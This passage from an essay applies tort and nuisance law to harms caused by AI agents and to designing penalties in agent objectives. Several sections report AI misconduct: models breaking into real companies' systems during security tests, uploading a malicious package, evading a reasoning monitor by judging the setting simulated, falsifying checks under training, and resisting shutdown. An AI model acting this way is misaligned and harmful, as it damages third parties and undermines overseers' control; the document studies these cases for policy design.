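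Herbosch makes an exception for informed users. If a doctor knows a tool's error rate and relies on it anyway, he sees little sense in holding only the developer accountable. The same goes for somebody who replaces a lawyer with ChatGPT despite explicit warnings. He thinks a user's responsibility should grow with their ability to make an informed choice, though that ability may be small for something as complicated as a self-driving car. Like Ramakrishnan, he worries that too much liability would keep useful tools off the market.

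These exceptions concern harm that users can foresee. When a doctor's mistake injures a patient, the doctor at least knows there is a patient, but the employee who asks for a cleaner server may not know that another firm is at risk. Herbosch's reasons for holding users responsible are weaker in that case. His reasons for choosing the developer over the deployer are also weaker if the danger comes from how the deployer set up the server.

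In March 2026, the law professor Kyle Logue proposed a broader rule for physical injuries. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would have manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI systems, regardless of fault. Lawyers call this enterprise liability. He sets three conditions:

- The AI business must be the cheapest avoider that liability can actually deter.
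- Consumers must be practically impossible to deter. Logue thinks they are, partly because of cognitive biases and partly because health and disability insurers don't charge people more for using risky AI products.
- The remaining risk must be insurable, with accidents that happen independently of each other, so that the business can reasonably include the cost of coverage in its price.

He thinks injuries from self-driving cars, medical AI and robots meet all three conditions. Financial advice does not meet the last one, because a market crash hits everyone's investments at once and no adviser can control it. He would still hold an AI financial service strictly liable for failing to carry out an instruction properly.

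The deleted files aren't a physical injury to anyone, so Logue's proposal doesn't cover them, but his conditions are still useful. Liability may deter a business with valuable files from neglecting its backups, whereas health insurance doesn't deter consumers from using risky products. Wrong deletions on separate servers are also mostly independent, and therefore insurable, unless a faulty update makes the same agent delete the wrong files at thousands of companies on the same day.

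Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects to strict enterprise liability because, in his view, the usual argument for it ignores how much more expensive it would become to compensate victims through insurance. The party that can prevent a harm most cheaply can't necessarily insure against it most cheaply. If the other firm could insure itself for less than the company pays to cover the same loss, that saving has to be weighed against the weaker incentive to run the check.

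Making the most capable party pay can also change who builds the agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers whether agents built for a particular field should meet a higher standard than general-purpose agents used in the same field. The higher standard could discourage well-funded companies from building specialized agents and leave that work to companies with fewer resources, whose agents may be less safe.

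### Tests that reached real companies

Incidents from 2026 show how hard it can be to name one cheapest avoider. Anthropic was testing whether its Claude models could break into computers, using tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. In each test, a model received a fictional scenario and instructions to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits, and they stated that the model had no internet access, when a setup mistake had left the connection open. In four incidents, models broke into real organizations' systems.

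The people running the tests could have prevented the incidents in which Claude reached the internet during Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes them to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner, neither of which knew that the internet connection was open. Checking every connection beforehand or watching the logs during the tests would have helped to reveal it. Anthropic also thought that clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Any of these precautions would presumably have cost far less than retraining a model.

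By September, Anthropic had found more fault with the models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognize a real system.

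The researchers also reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the environment was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often.

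Anthropic believes that isolating the tests properly would have prevented the incidents, which makes the people who set up the tests look like the least-cost avoiders. But isolation prevents harm only in the tests where it works, while a better model is safer wherever people use it. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so they might behave differently on the real internet.

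Suppose one test in a hundred has an open connection by mistake. If the model attacks a real system in 80% of those cases, eight tests in a thousand end in an attack. If it attacks in 30%, three in a thousand do. Better checks that leave only one test in a thousand open would reduce those figures to 0.8 and 0.3 in a thousand. In this example, checking the connections prevents more attacks than improving the model, but improving the model still prevents more than half of the attacks that remain.

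The model's behavior also affects how well other people's precautions work. A clearer instruction helps only if the model follows it. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems, which checks a model's reasoning for reckless behavior, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the surroundings were simulated.

Even the victims could have helped prevent the harm, since the models got in partly through weak passwords and pages that required no login. Better passwords cost little and also keep out human intruders. A court could reasonably expect a company to take such precautions, but not to prepare for a laboratory's test escaping onto the internet.

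A court would have had difficulty dividing the blame because the explanation for the incidents changed. In July, Anthropic considered them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. It revised that view only after experiments that required access to the models and their internal workings, which none of the victims had. In the meantime, it said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa found that when nobody knows whom a court will blame, each party can end up waiting for the other to act first. A company that treats the responsibility as its own has no reason to wait.

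## What does nuisance law say about harm that comes with useful activity?

A wrong deletion is an accident that doesn't happen on most runs of the agent, but other side effects happen every time. Suppose the company's agent also compresses its archives each night, which slows the shared server and costs the other firm $30 a month in lost work. Moving the job to another machine would cost the company $50 a month. The request to compress the archives did not mention the other firm, so the slowdown began as an unlisted side effect. Once the other firm complains, the company knows that its agent is harming that firm, but it still has a good reason to run the job.

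Under negligence law, the other firm can't recover its loss. The chance of harm in Hand's formula is now 100%, so the expected loss is $30, less than the $50 the precaution would cost. The company is therefore not careless for skipping the precaution, and the other firm keeps losing $30 every month. Nuisance law lets a court decide separately whether the activity may continue and whether its owner has to pay for the harm.

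### When knowing about a harm makes it intentional

The Texas Supreme Court uses the word "nuisance" for a type of injury, not a type of conduct. If carelessness or an abnormally dangerous activity causes the injury, the rules for those apply. But most private nuisances are intentional, in an unusually wide sense. North Carolina's highest court, quoted in the legal chapter *Private Nuisance*, counts an interference as intentional if the person responsible wants it, knows it is happening, or knows it is substantially certain to happen. A brickmaker who regrets the smoke still intends it in this sense, as does the company after the first complaint, and being careful is not a defense for either of them.

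An intentional interference must also be unreasonable before anyone has to pay for it. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an earlier edition of the summary of American law that defines abnormally dangerous activities, sets a threshold and several alternative tests for liability.

| Section | Test |
|---|---|
| 821F | The harm must be significant, and of a kind that a normal person, or property in normal condition and normal use, would suffer. |
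| 826(a) | The interference is unreasonable if the gravity of the harm outweighs the utility of the conduct. |
| 826(b) | It is also unreasonable if the harm is serious and the activity could still continue after paying for this and similar harm to others. |
| 829A | It is also unreasonable if the harm is severe and greater than the victim should have to bear without compensation. |

To judge the gravity of the harm under 826(a), a court considers the harm's extent and character, the social value of the use it disrupts, whether that use suits the neighborhood, and how hard it would be for the victim to avoid the harm. To judge the utility of the conduct, the court considers the social value of its main purpose, whether it suits the neighborhood, and how impractical it would be to prevent the harm.

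Section 826(b) covers activities that pass this weighing but seriously harm someone. Three versions of the nightly job show how the two parts of section 826 work together. They assume that $30 a month is serious harm and that social value can be measured in dollars. A court would not readily accept either assumption.

| Worth to the company | Benefit to other customers | Does the harm outweigh the utility? | Could the job continue after paying $30? | Who bears the $30 |
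|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0 | No | Yes | The company |
| $20 | $0 | Yes | No | The company |
| $20 | $100 | No | No | The other firm |

The last row is the controversial one. The English judges in *Powell v. Fall* thought that an activity should stop if it can't pay for its damage, but under 826(b) being unable to pay is a reason to excuse the activity. That protects useful work whose benefits go mostly to outsiders, but it also gives a business a reason to look poorer than it is.

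Some courts dislike 826(b) for the opposite reason, that it makes useful businesses pay too readily. Idaho's Supreme Court refused to adopt it in 1985, according to PastPaperHero's *Carpenter v. Double R Cattle Co*, a summary of the case. Idaho courts weigh the harm against the usefulness of the conduct and the interests of the community, and if these outweigh the harm, the neighbors get nothing.

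### The cement plant near Albany

A court that finds a nuisance must still choose a remedy. An injunction orders the activity to stop, while damages let it continue but make the defendant pay for the harm. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, faced this choice in *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970). Dirt, smoke and vibration from a large cement plant were damaging neighboring land. The plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. The trial court valued the total permanent damage to the seven landowners at $185,000.

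This comparison was irrelevant under New York's existing rule, which gave the victim an injunction whenever a nuisance caused substantial damage. In an earlier case, the court had granted an injunction against a pulp mill worth more than $1 million because it was costing a farmer about $100 a year. Following that rule would have closed the cement plant at once.

The judges considered giving the company 18 months to find a cleaner process. The majority rejected this because the whole cement industry had the same problem, and one company couldn't control how fast the research went. Instead it ordered an injunction that would end once the company paid the landowners for all their losses, past and future. The company could then go on polluting the land, and neither the landowners nor later owners could sue over it again.

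Judge Jasen dissented because he thought the court was licensing a wrong for a fee, and that the company would have no incentive to clean up after paying. The majority expected the risk of such payments to encourage research. They can both be right, because an owner who hasn't yet paid can save money by polluting less, while Atlantic Cement had to pay the same lump sum whatever it did afterward. A monthly charge based on the actual dust would have preserved the incentive, but it would have required measuring the dust every month and might have sent the parties back to court.

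### A right to refuse or a right to be paid

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gave lawyers the standard vocabulary for this choice. The law first decides who has the entitlement, such as a right to clean air or a right to pollute. It then decides how strongly to protect it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it by paying a price that a court or another public body sets. A court that grants a landowner an injunction is applying a property rule, and a court that awards only damages is applying a liability rule.

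On the server, the possible outcomes are as follows.

| Rule | If the firms cannot bargain | If they can bargain |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | The job stays, and the other firm loses $30. | The same, because the other firm would pay at most $30 to stop a job that costs $50 to move. |
| Damages | The job stays, and the company pays $30. | The same. |
| Injunction | The company moves the job for $50. | The job stays, and the company pays between $30 and $50. |

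If the firms settle at $40, each is $10 better off than if the company obeys the injunction and moves the job. The other firm profits from the slowdown because it receives $40 for a $30 loss. Coase argued that if bargaining is easy, the job stays where it is under every rule. If bargaining is difficult, an injunction makes the company spend $50 to prevent a $30 loss.

Bargaining gets harder as the number of victims grows. In an example from Calabresi and Melamed, a town wants to turn 1,000 plots of land into a park. The owners value each plot at $8,000, or $8 million in total, and the townspeople would pay up to $10 million. Everyone could gain, but if enough owners hold out for a share of the extra $2 million, the total price passes $10 million and the town doesn't get its park. If 20 firms each lose $1.50 a month to the nightly job, and each demands $3 to accept it, the company will move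 the job instead of paying $60. The seven landowners near Albany could have held out for far more than their losses, since each could have kept the plant closed.

Having no liability creates the reverse problem. If the job cost 20 firms $4 each, $80 in total, they ought to pay the company $50 to move it. But each firm would benefit from the move whether or not it contributed, so each has a reason to let the others pay. If the company owes damages, it compares $80 with $50 and moves the job without negotiation.

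The weakness of damages is that the court may set them at the wrong amount. Suppose the slowdown costs the other firm $60, because it delays the payroll, but the firm can prove only $30. The company pays $30 and keeps the job where it is, although moving it would cost less than the harm. If the other firm had an injunction instead, it would refuse any offer below $60, and the company would move the job. Calabresi and Melamed therefore recommend property rules where bargaining is inexpensive or the court is confident about who can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. They recommend liability rules where bargaining is expensive and the court is unsure who that is.

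They also noticed a possibility that other writers had missed. A polluter could have the right to pollute, protected only by a liability rule, so the neighbors could stop the pollution by compensating the polluter. They thought judges would seldom be able to impose this, partly because it would be hard to divide the bill among many neighbors.

About a month before their article appeared, the Arizona Supreme Court had done nearly that in *Spur Industries, Inc. v. Del E. Webb Development Co.* (1972). Spur ran a cattle feedlot in farming country west of Phoenix. In 1959, the developer Del Webb bought some 20,000 acres nearby at $750 an acre, much less than land near the city cost, and began building a retirement town called Sun City. The houses and the feedlot both expanded until they nearly met. By then Spur had 20,000 to 30,000 cattle, enough at the higher number to produce over a million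 pounds of wet manure a day. Spur managed the feedlot well, but the flies and the smell kept residents indoors and made more than 1,300 of Webb's lots unfit to sell for housing.

The Supreme Court of Arizona ordered Spur to leave to protect the residents. It also ordered Webb to pay Spur's reasonable costs of moving or closing, because Webb had profited from cheap rural land and could have foreseen what would happen to Spur. If Webb had been the only party harmed, the court would have refused the injunction. Webb was the only developer to charge, so the court did not have to decide how to divide the costs. It limited this duty to pay to developers who foreseeably bring a population to an agricultural or industrial area and so make an injunction against a lawful business necessary.

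### Does a public benefit excuse the harm?

Open Casebook's *Nuisance*, a teaching text, describes two views of what a court does in a nuisance case. The court may be finding the boundary between two people's property rights, or acting as a regulator that decides whose interests should prevail. Weighing the gravity of the harm against the utility of the activity fits the second view. English judges have recently moved firmly toward the first.

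In *Fearn and others v Board of Trustees of the Tate Gallery* (2023), the UK Supreme Court divided three to two. The Tate Modern art museum in London has a viewing gallery on the top floor of an extension. The gallery drew an estimated 500,000 to 600,000 visitors a year. Flats with glass walls stood about 34 meters away, and visitors peered in, waved, took photographs and occasionally used binoculars. The trial judge thought the gallery was a reasonable use of the museum's land and pointed out that the residents had bought glass flats and could put up blinds.

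For the majority, Lord Leggatt rejected this approach. A court should first ask whether the defendant has substantially interfered with the ordinary use of the claimant's land. If so, the defendant is liable unless it was itself making a common and ordinary use of its own land, with proper consideration for the neighbors. Living in a flat is an ordinary use, but running a public viewing platform is not, even for a museum. The exception rests on reciprocity, in that people have to put up with the noise of a neighbor's children because they make similar noise themselves. The Tate let crowds look into the residents' flats, and the residents did nothing similar to the Tate.

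The view's value to the public did not affect whether the Tate was liable. It could affect only the remedy, by persuading a court to award damages instead of closing part of the gallery. The UK Supreme Court sent the question of remedy back to the High Court. Lord Leggatt relied on Baron Bramwell's argument in an 1862 case about a man whose brick kilns polluted his neighbor's air. Bramwell argued that if an activity benefits the public overall, its gains exceed its losses, so the people who gain can afford to compensate the people who lose.

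Bramwell's argument is persuasive about fairness, but it assumes that somebody can collect the gains. The viewing gallery, for example, charges no entry fee. Similarly, consider the version of the nightly job that is worth $20 to the company and $100 to other customers. If the company had to pay $30 in compensation, it would end the job unless those customers contributed at least $10. The American rule keeps this valuable job running by leaving the other firm uncompensated.

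The two dissenting judges agreed that constant viewing could be a nuisance. But according to a UK Supreme Court press summary (2023), they preferred an objective standard of reasonableness, with compromise on both sides and attention to the character of the area. Under that standard, the trial judge was entitled to count against the residents that their glass walls were unusual and that ordinary screening was available.

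### Free effects, charges and constraints

Translated into an agent's objective, nuisance law would treat side effects in three ways. Nobody seems to have published such a translation, so this one is an inference from the cases:

- An effect below a threshold of significance would be free.
- An expected harm above the threshold would bring a charge equal to the harm, however valuable the task.
- An action that a court would stop with an injunction would be unavailable to the agent, whatever reward it offered.

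With a threshold, an agent would pay nothing for the trivial effects that worried Lindner and colleagues. If the company sets the threshold at $5 a month per neighbor, the agent can ignore a delay of a few milliseconds. But the designer has to measure harm over a whole month, because if the threshold applied to each action, the agent could split the nightly job into 30 runs that each cost the other firm $1, and never pay anything. Even with a monthly total, ten agents from ten companies could each cost the other firm $4 a month, and the firm would lose $40 without any of them paying.

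*Fearn* is a better model for the charge than the weighing test in section 826(a). Suppose the job is worth $200 to the company, and the agent could run it more gently for $10 a month, which would reduce the other firm's loss from $30 to $10. If the agent owes nothing whenever the job is worth more than the harm, it has no reason to spend the $10, but if it is charged for the harm anyway, it spends $10 to save $20 and still runs the job. A court that weighs utility can ask whether the harm was practicable to prevent, but somebody has to tell the court about the gentler setting, whereas the charge gives the agent a reason to look for one.

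This charge applies to known harm, so an agent could lower it by not finding out what harm it causes. A designer would do better to base the charge on a separate monitor's measurements or on complaints. Recurring harms are easier to catch this way than accidents, because the other firm has a chance to notice the slowdown and report it. Overman and Bayati's method, which raises the penalty weight after each observed harm, could use such reports.

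Judge Jasen's objection to the lump sum also applies to some impact penalties. A penalty with a stepwise inaction baseline counts a change only once, so the agent, like the cement company, has no further reason to reduce the harm. For continuing harm, the designer should penalize the agent for every month the slowdown persists.

### When a charge is not enough

Calabresi and Melamed argue that the law punishes a thief, instead of only making him pay for what he took, because he could have made the owner an offer. He knew what he wanted and who owned it, whereas a careless driver, who only has to pay for the harm, doesn't know in advance whom he might hit and can't negotiate with everyone on the road. If a thief only had to pay a court's estimate of the value, anyone could force an owner to sell at that price, which might be far below what the owner would accept. The law adds a punishment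 on top of the value to stop people from turning property rules into liability rules whenever they like.

A designer could make the same distinction. Even after checking ownership, the file-clearing agent may delete the other firm's files by mistake. That risk puts it in the driver's position, where a charge for expected harm is suitable. A constraint against any risk to strangers would prevent it from clearing files at all. If the check shows that a folder belongs to the other firm, the agent is in the thief's position. It knows whose files they are and can ask, so it should be forbidden to delete them without consent.

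The constraint also protects files whose value the designer doesn't know. With a $10,000 charge, the agent would delete a folder worth $50,000 to its owner if the freed space brought in $12,000 of reward. The constraint requires it to leave the folder alone until the owner agrees.

This differs from an ordinary ban because the other firm can consent to the harm. The two firms may be happy to settle the slowdown for $40 a month, and an agent that could never accept their agreement would waste money. Calabresi and Melamed have a separate category, inalienable entitlements, for things that even a willing owner may not sell, often because the sale would hurt outsiders. Customers' medical records might belong there. The other firm can agree to a slower server, but it shouldn't be able to let the agent publish its customers' diagnoses, because the customers would bear the loss.

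A constraint that depends on consent also needs someone to answer. If the reviewer stayed silent, as in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, an agent under a strict property rule would wait forever, even to make a change that everyone would welcome. If 20 neighbors had to consent, a single silent one could block the job. Calabresi and Melamed would switch from a property rule to a liability rule under those conditions, so the designer might replace the constraint with a charge when there are many owners and the harm is small and reversible. This would exclude deleting someone's only copy of a file, because the loss could be large and permanent.

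### Servers are not land

The other firm would probably lose an actual nuisance case. In England, a claimant needs a legal interest in the affected land, usually a right to exclusive possession, and the other firm only rents space on a machine. The closest English case may be *Hunter v. Canary Wharf* (1997), in which a new tower interfered with television reception. The claim failed because the tower's mere presence caused the interference, and landowners are generally free to build. The House of Lords left open whether losing a signal could ever be a nuisance.

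An impact penalty can apply without a plaintiff who holds a lease, so this obstacle matters less for the agent's objective than it would in court. The reliance on local custom is a harder problem. Courts can judge what is ordinary on a residential street because people have lived on such streets for a long time. An English judge remarked in 1879 that a nuisance in Belgrave Square, a fashionable part of London, might not be one in Bermondsey, which was full of tanneries. Nobody has comparable experience of how much of a shared server an agent may ordinarily use at two in the morning. An agent would also have trouble learning the local practice if it is as bad at telling rules from habits as the models that Wynn and colleagues tested.

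What counts as ordinary use also changes as agents spread. If only one of the 20 tenants on a shared server has an agent run a heavy job at night, the job is unusual and that tenant should pay. If 19 do, a court following *Fearn* might call it an ordinary use and charge nobody. That could be fair among the 19, since each slows the others' work and has its own slowed in the same way, but the twentieth tenant, which runs no agents, would get nothing in return for a much slower server.

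## Does a rule made for people who can pay work on an AI agent?

Tort law is suited to defendants who have money and want to keep it. An AI agent usually has no money of its own, so a rule that works on a company may fail when a designer copies it into the agent's objective or a court tries to apply it to the agent.

### A charge that nobody receives

A penalty in an agent's objective doesn't compensate the victim, which can be an advantage if the only goal is deterrence. In Shavell's model, injurers and victims both choose well when injurers pay the state and victims bear their own losses, because each side then faces the full cost of the harm.

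Suppose an injurer acts z times and spends x on care each time, while a victim runs the risk t times and spends y on care each time. An accident costs h and has probability p(x, y). The best outcome for the two of them together maximizes

b(z) + v(t) − zx − ty − zt · p(x, y) · h

where b and v are the benefits each gets from their own activity. An injurer who pays the state for all the harm maximizes b(z) − zx − zt · p(x, y) · h. A victim who gets no compensation maximizes v(t) − ty − zt · p(x, y) · h. Each leaves out only the other's benefits and spending on care, which they don't control.

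On the shared server, the other firm can move its files elsewhere for $100 a month. Under strict liability, it stays because the company compensates it for its losses. The company makes three runs, and the two firms gain $145 together. If the company paid damages to the state instead, the other firm would face $150 of expected losses from those three runs, so it would move. The company could then drop the ownership check and make all six runs, which are worth $565. The two firms would gain $465 together after the cost of the move.

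But the other firm would have paid $100 a month to move away from somebody else's agent, and nobody would owe it compensation. If it had never heard of the agent, it would stay and bear the whole $10,000 loss when an accident happened. Shavell points out that liability also works as a kind of insurance for victims, which a penalty doesn't provide. The other firm could buy its own policy, but an insurer that didn't know about the agent would have trouble setting the premium. A fine raises money that the state could spend on victims, but an agent's penalty is just a number and raises none.

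The best reply is that a court can order compensation separately. Full compensation for each loss would remove the other firm's reason to move the files, but a flat payment would not. If the company paid the other firm $100 a month whether or not the files stayed, that firm would still move them and would end up no worse off. But a flat payment only works if somebody knows about the other firm beforehand, which is often not the case when a side effect is unlisted.

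### Guessing the loss in advance

A court can value the files after they are gone, but a penalty can guide the agent's decision only if the files are valued beforehand. Even an estimate that is right on average can lead to bad decisions, because the agent chooses where to act.

Suppose losing any folder costs its owner $100, and deleting one earns the agent $50. A $100 penalty would prevent every deletion. But the designer sets the penalty by estimating the loss from how recently someone opened the folder, which gives $20 for half of the folders and $180 for the rest. Although the estimates average the correct $100, the agent deletes every folder with a $20 penalty, doing $100 of damage each time for $50 of reward.

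Courts make mistakes too, but a company deciding whether to run the check doesn't know if a future court will value the files too high or too low, so errors that average out leave its expected bill unchanged. Training, by contrast, applies the same scoring rule to an agent thousands of times and strengthens whatever behavior scores well, including behavior that scores well only because the rule is wrong.

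Something similar already happens with the automated graders that developers use in training. Ramakrishnan quotes a May 2026 report in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains that training with such graders can reward a model for exploiting their flaws. Companies told METR about models that falsified checks or took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and METR inferred that the training incentives caused this behavior. This is only indirect evidence about impact penalties, because the report describes models gaming the grading of their tasks.

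The designer can correct the estimate over time, though. If the company has to pay for actual losses, the designer can learn from each claim where the penalty was too low and raise it before the next round of training. These corrections come too late for the first victims, and won't happen at all if victims can't find out whose agent deleted their files. The designer can also set a high penalty from the start. A penalty of $180 for every folder would have prevented all the bad deletions in the example, but it would also have prevented useful deletions of worthless folders.

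### Would an agent respond to the law?

A legislature could also make the agent itself liable. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that this will become necessary because people can't watch or control everything their agents do. They compare holding only humans liable to a legal system that could hold only Walmart responsible if one of its employees went on a murderous rampage.

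Arbel and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on agents having feelings. An agent that pursues a goal already changes its plan when a tool is missing or a method is slow, so a competent agent should also account for a fine that takes away money or computing power it needs. The fine can only deter the agent if it hinders the agent's goal and the agent knows about it. To persuade skeptics, Arbel and colleagues built an interactive simulation that shows visitors how language models react to changing legal incentives. A real court might still fail to deter a model that reacts to a payoff described in a simulation.

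*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested this more systematically. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and chose a supplier of printer toner. An environmental rule required a certified supplier, but the cheapest certified one charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. The study varied the fine and the chance of an audit. Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier 34% of the time when the fine was $2,400 and an audit was unlikely, and every time when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied at least 90% of the time whatever the fine, as long as the prompt stated the rule as a command. Each setting had only 25 runs, so the individual percentages are rough, but some models clearly weigh a threatened fine against the savings.

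It is less clear whether agents learn from punishment after the fact. In *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), sanctions in a simulated town did not change the later behavior of the agents that received them. But all the sanctioned agents ran on Grok models, the main offender's prompt had set it up to cause conflict, and the researchers were testing a protocol they had helped design. *Law in Silico* (2025) found that a language model simulating people in several countries produced less crime as the perceived punishment became more severe, but this may reflect what the model has learned about humans more than how an agent would respond to a penalty of its own.

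Sanctions don't have to involve money. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that other agents restrict their dealings with an agent that breaks the rules until it puts things right. It also suggests that agents could signal disapproval to one another, but notes that the effect of this on later conduct is unknown. Restricting an agent's dealings would at least limit the damage, even if the agent learned nothing.

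These doubts matter much less for a penalty in training. Training changes the model directly, so the model doesn't have to know about the penalty, fear it or remember it.

### Which agent is liable?

Before a court can fine an agent, it has to identify which agent caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues' main example is set in 2030, when a householder lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult several other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defense contractor's connection. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the route.

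Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identification to mean tying each action to a responsible human, and "thick" identification to mean working out which copies and programs share a stable set of goals and so count as one agent. They illustrate the need for thick identification with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, a court has to punish both, and Anna may even confess to protect Betty.

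Some evidence suggests that models can differ in a similar way. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. A threat to delete one copy may have little effect on such a model if other copies survive.

One proposal is a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate, so a victim could trace the action to the A-corp and its owners. The certificates use familiar technology and would help victims even if only humans were liable. The agents in charge would need the A-corp's money and computing power to pursue their goals, which would give them a reason to avoid lawsuits and to share control only with agents that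 had the same goals. Badly run A-corps would eventually run out of resources. The idea that this competition would sort AI systems into coherent agents is still a prediction.

A designer faces a similar problem. If the penalty counts only the files that the main agent deletes itself, the agent can avoid it by giving the deletions to a subagent, so the penalty has to cover the effects of the whole team.

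### Harm beyond anyone's assets

An A-corp might not have enough money to pay for the harm it causes, and Arbel and colleagues would normally limit its owners' liability to their stake in it. If an A-corp with $2,000 deletes files worth $10,000, the victim could have to bear $8,000 of the loss. A court might still hold the owners personally liable, for instance because they gave the A-corp too little capital.

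Large developers could face the same problem on a much greater scale. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets choosing between a cautious release of a model, with a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and a more profitable release, with a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no reason to prefer the cautious release. He argues that negligence would give it a reason, because it might escape liability and keep its assets if it took enough care.

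He also gives a more detailed example, in which a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a possible $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programs. The table shows the costs, calculated from his figures, assuming that the developer can't pay more than $5 billion in damages.

| Safety program | Chance of catastrophe | Program plus all expected harm | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost if a court requires the $50 million program | Developer's cost if a court requires the $200 million program |
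|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the $10 million program. If a negligence rule requires the $50 million program, the developer adopts it. But if the court requires the $200 million program, which is best for society, the developer does better by spending $10 million and risking bankruptcy. Even with no program, the risk is 2% and the developer expects to lose $100 million, which is less than the $200 million program costs. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the stronger programs, but on his figures that seems true only of the $50 million one, unless the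 developer also cares about something besides these costs, such as its reputation.

Damages after a catastrophe are therefore not enough. Weil would have courts award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, before a catastrophe happens. In his example, an AI system struggles to recruit people honestly for a trial of a risky drug, so it manipulates them into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company would pay for those injuries and for having risked a much larger disaster that no one could insure.

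This depends on near misses being common. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are only 10, he doubts that the damages would deter the most extreme risks, and he would consider requiring AI systems to get official approval, as new drugs must. The court would also have to estimate the damage from a disaster that never happened, which is at least as hard as setting an agent's penalty in advance.

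Compulsory insurance would let victims be paid from the insurer's money as well as the developer's. If premiums rose with the risk, the developer would also have a reason to make its model safer before any accident. But Weil points out that regulators would first need to estimate the most harm each system could do, and insurers would need similar estimates to set their premiums. Both estimates probably require better ways to test models.

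Ramakrishnan worries that liability gives developers a reason not to test thoroughly, because their records can later show that they knew about a danger, which may expose them to punitive damages. He therefore wants the government or independent experts to make sure developers investigate the risks properly.

A penalty in an agent's objective isn't limited by what anyone can pay. If the agent has to choose between a plan with a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage and one with a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion, the designer can set the penalty at $10 billion for the first and $50 billion for the second, even though nobody could pay for either disaster. In this respect, the penalty works better than making someone pay damages. But a developer that would go bankrupt after either disaster has little financial reason to include the penalty.

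### Prices and prohibitions

These problems all concern how to price harm correctly, but some legal scholars reject pricing it. *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (Keating, 2018) objects to treating physical injury as just another cost. A person may reasonably accept a risk for a larger benefit to themselves, but Keating thinks cost-benefit analysis is wrong to apply the same reasoning when one person benefits and another is hurt. He also thinks avoiding harm matters more than providing benefits, because death or disability takes away basic powers to act, and few benefits add anything comparable.

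Keating finds three standards of precaution in American law. Suppose the other firm on the server is a hospital, and each wrong deletion has a small chance of seriously injuring a patient. An economist values the average harm from each wrong deletion at $10,000.

| Standard | How much precaution it requires | Application to the server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-justified | Enough that any further precaution would cost more than the harm it prevents | The $40 check |
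| Feasible | As much as possible without endangering the activity | The $90 check, if the company could still afford to clear the server |
| Safe | Enough that no significant risk remains, whatever the cost | No clearing until the hospital's records are out of the agent's reach |

These standards are in use. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires the greatest achievable reduction in hazardous air pollutants, and a 1996 law on pesticide residue in food requires a reasonable certainty that the residue will harm nobody. Critics such as Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner see no defensible basis for the feasibility standard. In the server example, that standard makes the company spend an extra $50 to prevent $30 of expected harm. Keating replies that these critics assume injuries and money can be exchanged at some rate, which he disputes. His argument is about physical harm, so it gives little reason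 to treat a lost spreadsheet the same way.

A designer who agrees with Keating could have the agent rule out every plan with a significant risk of serious injury before it compares rewards. The agent would copy the feasibility standard by choosing the safest plan that still completes the task.

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal economist Robert Cooter distinguished a price, which someone pays for doing something permitted, from a sanction, which is a penalty for doing something forbidden. He recommended prices where officials can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is right, and sanctions where they know what people should do but can't measure the harm well. On the server, his approach, like nuisance law, would put a charge on the nightly job that slows the other firm's work and prohibit the agent from deleting a folder it knows belongs to someone else.

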